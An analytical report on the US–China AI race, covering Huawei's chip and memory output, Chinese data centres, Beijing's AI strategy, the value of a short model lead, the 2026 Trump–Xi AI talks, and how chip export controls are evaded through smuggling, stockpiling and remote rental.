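Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed, which limits the second part of inference, when the model writes its answer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT will cost about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. The 950DT also moves data half as fast, so a customer may get as much memory speed per dollar from Huawei as from Nvidia, but less than a third as much arithmetic. Huawei is therefore a more serious competitor in running models than in training them. But it cannot make many chips. Even measured by memory speed, its output of chips with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

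### China's data centres and its share of world compute

Production estimates involve a lot of guesswork about secretive companies. Cottier and Bye instead used satellite pictures of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested which buildings were running.

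The study then assumed that each working building held the chips Huawei had been selling a few months before it opened. On that basis, it estimated that the buildings held 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. The study is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's production figures, since it uses them to estimate which chips are in the buildings.

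The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site. It would still have about eight times as much if Horinger's compute were at the top of the estimated range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI also projects that a single Meta site will have 3.7 million by then.

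Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site that may be a better comparison than Horinger. It is also in Inner Mongolia, and its chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The site has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s and could have 388,000 by late 2027. The largest American site already had about 490,000 in February 2026. China's largest site is therefore at least a year and a half behind America's, a shorter lag than in chips.

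Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, mainly from customs records, that 72% of all AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

China's 10% share is much higher than Huawei's production would suggest because it includes a lot of foreign hardware. Some of it is Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally or smuggled in. Many of Huawei's own chips also contain dies that TSMC made before 2025, which RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated were equivalent to about a million H100s. With only its own factories, China's share of new compute would be well below 10%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports growth of at least 60% for Huawei, but the world's new AI compute is growing by about 150% a year.

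### Large clusters of weaker chips

Huawei accepts that its chips are weaker than Nvidia's and tries to compensate by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* points out that Huawei's system has five times as many chips, each with a third of the performance, so the whole system does almost twice as much arithmetic as Nvidia's. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, is meant to link up to 8,192 chips, and its successor up to 15,488. Huawei told CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, that these two systems would be the most powerful in the world "for years to come".

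Such systems are hard to use well. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it connects 64 of them closely in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group, and joins eight groups together. Data that travels between groups may have to queue. This design suits some tasks better than others. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, can spread its experts over many chips, so that each weak chip has less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are mostly tiny. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well its largest systems handle harder tasks.

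Software is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the programming tools for Chinese chips buggy, unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but had to go back to Nvidia. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has since said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek now intends to fill a one-gigawatt site with Huawei chips, starting in late 2027 or early 2028. If these reports are right, the software has become good enough for serious work.

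Clustering chips doesn't give Huawei more of them, though. By September 2026 customers had installed more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would be equivalent to about 290,000 H100s, or roughly what Nvidia makes in five days. McGuire calculated that, even in his aggressive case, Huawei could build only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks.

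China's best models depend on how many chips a single developer can bring together for training, not just on the national total, and China could give one or two companies a large share of its chips. A site of the size that Epoch AI expects in Ulanqab by late 2027 would allow much larger training runs than Chinese chips have supported so far. Concentrating chips this way could therefore matter within a year or so, but only for training. Those companies would still need chips to serve customers and run experiments, and so would their Chinese competitors.

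### More memory and more factories

SMIC's expansion would not change the forecast much before 2028, because Huawei could already get more logic dies than it has memory for. Huawei is also building its own chip factories, which face the same limit. Extra logic dies would become useful if memory stopped being scarce, or if Huawei chose to make many more chips without HBM.

Chinese memory makers could make more of a difference. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Beijing also seems to consider HBM the bottleneck. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but, as Patel and colleagues noted, did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

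Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's memory industry processes 2 million wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s a year, up from 880,000. That would be enough to train very large models, but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030. The calculation is very rough because it assumes a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

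A change in American policy could ease China's chip shortage faster than Chinese factories could. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in a year, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Smuggled memory would help less. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to get ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese suppliers, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

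### Stacked logic and a Chinese EUV machine

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to fit as many transistors into a given area as a single layer made with a 1.4 nm process would hold, although SMIC's process would still be several generations older. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans to use the method in its AI chips from 2030. China has a large packaging industry, and American rules don't cover many of the machines for bonding dies.

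Stacking is harder with AI chips than with phone chips because AI chips are much larger, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres have no defects. At the same defect rate per square millimetre, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would have none. If Huawei stacked two dies at random, about half of the phone stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1% of the large ones would (0.12 × 0.12). Using smaller dies and testing them before assembly would improve these odds. AI chips also produce far more heat, which is harder to remove from a stack.

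An EUV machine would fix the cause of the problem, SMIC's older process. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built the Chinese prototype. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. China might be quicker, since it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before. But it has to replace the specialised mirrors and lasers that ASML buys from its suppliers, and build enough machines to equip whole factories.

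Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese chipmaking machines to matter until after 2030, but they are the main reason to doubt that the American advantage will last much longer than that. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because China may have mastered EUV by then, just as American companies run short of electricity. For that to happen, China would need good machines, enough memory and several years to build factories, and the United States would have to fail to solve its power problem. All of this is possible in the 2030s, but nobody has good evidence yet about how likely it is.

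## The view that China is pursuing adoption rather than supremacy

Some analysts believe the Chinese government mainly wants factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to use AI, and isn't trying to build the world's best model. If they are right, a shortage of chips does less damage to China, and ranking countries by their best model measures something its government doesn't much care about.

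Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, put this view to a congressional committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool to improve many industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. In his account, China concentrates on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them and building them into physical products.

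Robots are an example of the last of these. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing such robots on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. Chan concedes that American companies lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best AI models for robots. But he thinks they may struggle to manufacture on China's scale, because China already makes so many of the batteries, sensors and other parts.

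Adoption also requires chips, but mainly for inference, where Huawei is most competitive, and small, cheap models are good enough for many tasks. China could therefore adopt AI widely without matching American compute.

### Official plans and targets

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. In August 2025 it issued guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative that Premier Li Qiang had announced the year before. These are their main targets:

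| Target year | 2017 plan | AI Plus guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries; core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies and applications leading the world; core industry over 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | AI agents and smart devices reach more than 70% adoption |
| 2030 | Lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications; core industry over 1 trillion yuan | More than 90% adoption |
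| 2035 | | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

The 2017 plan counts against the view that Beijing cares only about adoption. In it, the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI theory and technology as well as applications, and it has not withdrawn that goal. The AI Plus targets focus much more on using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines do not include a method for measuring 90% adoption, so officials will have plenty of freedom to decide when they have reached it.

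The money targets are easier to meet than they sound. China's industry ministry estimated in January 2026 that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, five years ahead of schedule. The total depends on which companies the ministry counts, and it is a poor measure of how good their models are.

In October 2025, the Communist Party leadership published its recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It called for AI Plus to go ahead in full and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. Chan reports that the final plan prioritizes robots and other "embodied AI" and promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in chips. The party is therefore competing for a lead, but the recommendations describe it mainly as a lead in using AI across the economy.

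Chinese leaders describe their aims in similar terms. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, that China's AI development should be self-reliant and focused on applications. That July, Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies keep the technology to themselves. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on both countries to develop AI for the common good, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

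Few governments would admit to wanting AI in order to dominate others, so these statements don't prove much. Better evidence is that Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chip. If China's leaders expected AGI within a few years and thought it would decide which country dominated the world, they would presumably want every good chip they could get. An expert at the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, thinks they are prepared to accept short-term pain in return for independence later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese orders were still few.

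A government that expected a long race might behave the same way, though, since Washington could cut off the supply again. Beijing also seems divided. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a dispute between officials who want more compute for Chinese companies and security officials who distrust American chips. She suggests watching how many H200s actually arrive to see which side is winning.

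### Signs that China also wants the best models

Several Chinese companies openly aim for AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called it his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Chan acknowledges these ambitions but doesn't think they represent Chinese policymakers or the industry as a whole.

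Company founders may say such things partly to attract staff and investors, as American founders do. Still, if DeepSeek or Alibaba succeeded, the Chinese state could use the result even if it had not planned for it. It can also quickly direct chips and money to a private company if it changes its policy.

Senior officials have treated AI as more than a way to modernise factories. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was strategically important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. People who think China is racing for AGI prefer the first translation, but the official summary is too short to show which was meant. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to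 avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reviewed the debate and concluded that China does not seem to be racing for superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They point out that AI development has nothing like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who thinks the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. American technology companies have used the claim to argue against regulation, so they have reason to exaggerate, though it could still be true.

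China's leaders may not say in public what they think about AGI. The Politburo meets behind closed doors and publishes only short summaries. Outsiders don't know what Xi's advisers tell him about AGI, how soon he expects it, or whether he thinks the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. They also can't rule out a secret programme, since the Chinese state kept its project to build an EUV machine quiet for years. A project to train a frontier model would be harder to hide, because it would need a large share of China's scarce chips and a data centre that satellites could see.

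Knowing exactly what Beijing wants today might not help much in predicting what it will want in 2030. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to its lack of compute and capital. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A country in China's position might concentrate on cheap, useful AI even if it would rather have the best. Rendall and colleagues also worry that China might start racing because it believes the United States is racing.

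### What a lead of a few months is worth

Chan estimated in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the best American ones. For most technologies, such a short delay would hardly matter. People who think it could matter enormously for AI usually have in mind a process they call an intelligence explosion.

AI already writes much of the code that AI companies use. If it became good enough to do the rest of the research, a company could run a huge number of copies day and night to build a better model. That model would do research faster and help build the next one. The leading company would then make years of progress in months, and a rival six months behind could face far more advanced technology. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

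A simple example shows how much depends on whether AI does the research. Suppose a single number measures how good a country's AI is, and the leading country takes 12 months to double it. Each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The second country goes through the same stages six months later.

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last: 12 months, then 18, then 27. But if AI does the research, and AI that is twice as good gets through twice as much of it, each doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long: 12 months, then 9, then about 7. This table gives the leader's level divided by the follower's:

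| Months since the leader started | People do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 42 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| 45 | 1.2 | 14 |

The follower stays six months behind, but in the last column those six months give the leader a growing advantage. This result is very sensitive to the figure of 1.5, and nobody knows the real figure with any confidence. If each doubling required twice as much research as the last, the two effects would cancel out and the leader would stay 1.4 times as good. If it required more than twice as much, the leader's advantage would shrink even with AI doing all the work.

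The example also can't hold for long. In the last column, the leader would complete infinitely many doublings by month 48, so something would have to slow it down before then. Chips are an obvious candidate, because AIs doing research need compute both to think and to run experiments. A chip constraint would hurt China more than the United States, because China has far fewer chips. It would progress more slowly and fall further behind, rather than follow the same path six months later as the example assumes.

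A country with much better AI would still have to turn it into power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since started an AI investment fund, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" so that it could slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he had to assume China would not attack first and Washington would use its lead for safety.

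Sceptics also doubt that better AI would bring such an advantage so quickly. A brilliant design for a weapon or a factory still has to go through testing, procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A rival might also steal the leading model, though theft would help China less than it would help a country with enough chips to run many copies.

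In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But they were forecasting something that nobody has seen and that their own field would bring about.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology adds most to the power of the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, which need not be the country that invented it. He therefore thinks that comparisons of who invents what first miss the main way technology makes countries powerful.

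Electricity shows why adoption takes time. Many early factories replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came decades later, when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit the work. A lead of a few months in motor design would have done very little to speed this up.

Ding supports his theory with evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had the broadest base of mechanical skills. During the second, in the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemistry and much of science, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding thinks this happened because American industry spread machine tools and new production methods across many trades, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan would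 overtake them because it was strong in consumer electronics and memory chips. The United States gained more from computers, in Ding's view because it trained more people who could use them throughout the economy.

The three cases show that countries can lead in impressive technologies without overtaking their rivals. But three is a small sample, and the countries also differed in size, resources and politics.

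Ding's theory suggests that Beijing's emphasis on adoption is sensible, but he doubts that China is good at it. In a 2023 paper on China's "diffusion deficit", he divided the indicators in a global innovation index into those for creating technology and those for spreading it. China ranked on average more than 30 places lower for spreading technology than for creating it. Chinese businesses were far slower than American ones to adopt cloud computing, and far fewer Chinese than American universities had staff who published at leading AI conferences. Ding thinks observers had paid too much attention to consumer services such as mobile payments, which spread very quickly in China, and too little to ordinary businesses.

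Most of this evidence is older than ChatGPT, and China has since done well with some industrial technologies. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54% of the world total, which is evidence against a general inability to spread technology. But robots may be an easier case than AI. They go mainly to large factories, while AI Plus is meant to reach small firms, hospitals and local governments. An adoption target can also encourage officials to buy systems that nobody uses, much as local governments built data centres that stood empty.

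Ding's historical cases all involve technologies that people had to improve and learn to use. AI might differ on both counts. If it could do its own research, an early lead might grow too fast for slower countries to catch up by spreading the technology better. AI might also make diffusion easier, since a small company that can't hire a software engineer could use an AI agent instead. That would help with the weakness Ding describes in China, as long as China had enough chips to run the agents.

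The two views differ mainly about how AI will develop, and less about China. If Ding is right, a gap of a few months between the best models matters little, and China's success will depend on how its businesses use AI over the next ten or twenty years. If AI starts to speed up AI research, Beijing's patience over the H200 could turn out to be a serious mistake.

### The Trump–Xi meetings and the AI talks

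When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. They had not held direct talks on AI safety for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. Anthropic had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lee reports that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese networks remained exposed.

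On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi then visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. Their statements were nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

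Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. He added that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was still for American companies to stay ahead. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two governments have announced no limit on how capable a model either country may build, and such a limit would be the hardest kind of agreement to reach if both came to believe that a short lead could be decisive.

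## How well the chip restrictions hold

The forecasts in which China stays far behind are mostly based on the chips it can make for itself. They hold only if few foreign chips get in, and so far a great many have. Huawei obtained logic dies from TSMC through another company. Chinese buyers stockpiled foreign memory, smugglers brought in Nvidia's chips, and Chinese companies rented more chips in other countries. In 2026 Washington also licensed some sales, and those chips stayed out mainly because Beijing blocked them.

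### Logic dies from TSMC

After American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, TSMC kept making chips for other Chinese designers, including Sophgo. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo because a die Sophgo had ordered matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The US Commerce Department put Sophgo on its restricted list in January 2025.

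Estimates of how many dies Huawei received range from just over 2 million to nearly 3 million. Patel and colleagues, at the high end, put the number above 2.9 million. Their shipment figures also suggest when the supply would run out. Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024, mostly the 910B, which has one logic die. In 2025 they expected it to ship 653,000 of the two-die 910C and 152,000 others:

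2024: 507,000 × 1 ≈ 0.5 million dies

2025: 653,000 × 2 + 152,000 × 1 ≈ 1.5 million dies

If all of these came from TSMC, about 900,000 dies would be left for 2026, enough for 450,000 910C chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000. The two figures may be close partly by chance, since SMIC made some of the dies and some of TSMC's were probably defective. But they are consistent with the forecast by Patel and colleagues that the TSMC dies would run out by mid-2026.

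Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei has used shell companies to get networking chips and a data-centre processor from TSMC, and that the processor is made on a 5 nm process SMIC can't match. If they are right, Huawei can still get chips from TSMC, which leaves SMIC more capacity for AI chips.

Washington has tried to close this route by requiring fabs to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, explains that some designers now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

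### Stockpiled and smuggled memory

Most of the foreign memory reached China legally. The United States announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 7 million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies obtained. The press had reported for months that restrictions were coming, so buyers had time to prepare. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

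Smugglers then used a gap in the rules. The ban applied only to HBM sold on its own, so a supplier could attach it to a cheap chip and export the package. Patel and colleagues allege that two suppliers, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, provided chips that did not work but carried HBM. They think this trade stopped after they exposed it, because revenue returned to normal, but they do not rule out other sources.

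Nobody has a good figure for how much memory smugglers bring in now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 80,000 of its 950DT chips with smuggled HBM in 2026, which would require only about 320,000 stacks. That is less than 5% of what Samsung sold in one month, so customs officers could easily miss it.

### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to server makers, which sell complete machines to cloud companies and distributors, so Nvidia may never deal with the final user. A smuggler can therefore order servers through a company in a country where the sale is legal, then send them on to China with false papers.

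Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article favouring tighter controls, cites this figure. The smuggled compute equals about three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Smuggling estimates are very uncertain, and in 2025 the Center for a New American Security put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

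The opinion article also cites a New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence service, has made getting around the AI controls a national priority. If so, American investigators face a government as well as private traders.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known suspected intermediary. It reportedly handled at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments. Some of these chips allegedly ended up in China, and the US Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into whether they did. As of early December 2026, the department had not announced a conclusion.

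The case became a political scandal because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. In prepared remarks to Congress, Jensen Huang denied believing that she was a spy and denied giving her confidential information. He resigned from Nvidia in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later with President Trump's support.

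House investigators questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. His defence, according to Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, is that Nvidia did not know about the diversion. Members of both parties want to see any letters in which the Commerce Department warned Nvidia about Megaspeed, which could support his account or badly damage it. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in a transcript of more than 250 pages, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). That sounds evasive, but the count comes from his questioners and doesn't show which questions he couldn't answer.

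Two days later he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Scott raised the possibility of a "cover-up".

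*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia was working to strengthen its safeguards. Republican senator Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas for Nvidia's board members. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The hearing established that Nvidia's chief executive accepts that smuggling happens, but it produced no better estimate of its scale.

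### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia servers legally and rent them to engineers in Beijing, who would send in their data and collect the finished model over the internet. Training suits this arrangement because no customer is waiting for an immediate answer. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in the opinion article.

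The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply a third. Both shares are large, but adding them could be misleading because the two groups may define China's total differently.

The Commerce Department's first broad rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Data centre operators also need a licence if they start serving such customers later. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

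The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

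1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This limit is low for frontier training, but it would still allow useful work. With 760 H100s, DeepSeek could repeat the final training run of its V3 model in around five months.

A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit in several places. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so this would be a poor way to train one large model. It would work better for inference or for many small experiments, which don't need all the chips in one cluster.

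The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media, may be harder to police. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same threat, but the chips that run them can also train language models, and ByteDance does both. An inspector would have to find out what the software was doing, not just count the servers.

An operator that already owns the chips needs a licence to rent them to Chinese customers in large enough numbers, so the opinion article goes too far in objecting that the rule covers hardware but not renting. The rule's weaknesses are more in its enforcement and legal basis. Sellers are responsible for what they know about a data centre's customers, but they may know very little if a customer uses a local company to hide its identity. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal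 status of earlier rentals contestable, so courts may have to decide how far the bureau's powers extend. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has yet to pass it.

The Commerce Department also reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it grants. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). It may mean that officials outside the Commerce Department wanted a tougher policy. China's Commerce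 Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

### Legal sales of the H200

While the US government was tightening control over rented chips, it was allowing China to buy some outright. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department published the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. The conditions apply to chips below 21,000 TPP that are already on sale in the United States. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

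Each shipment of H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must also pass through the United States on its way to China so that an independent American laboratory can test samples. Washington takes its share of the sale by charging a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States.

McGuire's calculation assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 3 million would have been about 9% of the compute he expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would have given each company 750,000. Any one of the four could then have built a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the time. Far fewer chips arrived:

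| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| McGuire's assumption for 2026 | 3 million |
| Licences requested for Nvidia and AMD chips | 3.4 million |
| Licences approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s received by several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each |

The licence figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some critics think the department checked buyers poorly. For example, Alibaba and Tencent had approvals although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, and the committee says Nvidia proposed to sell through possible smuggling fronts. But the records don't show that any of the approved chips reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than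 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that they are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of sales. In August the company said H200s for China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. Sales over the two quarters were therefore less than $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that is at most about 130,000 chips, or 4% of McGuire's figure.

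This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $15 billion at the same price. The chip count comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and it may be wrong. Or Nvidia may not yet have counted most of those chips as sold. Either way, most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in the first half of the year can't have been licensed H200s, since the first small batches seem to have arrived in the summer. The rest must have been other models or have come by other routes.

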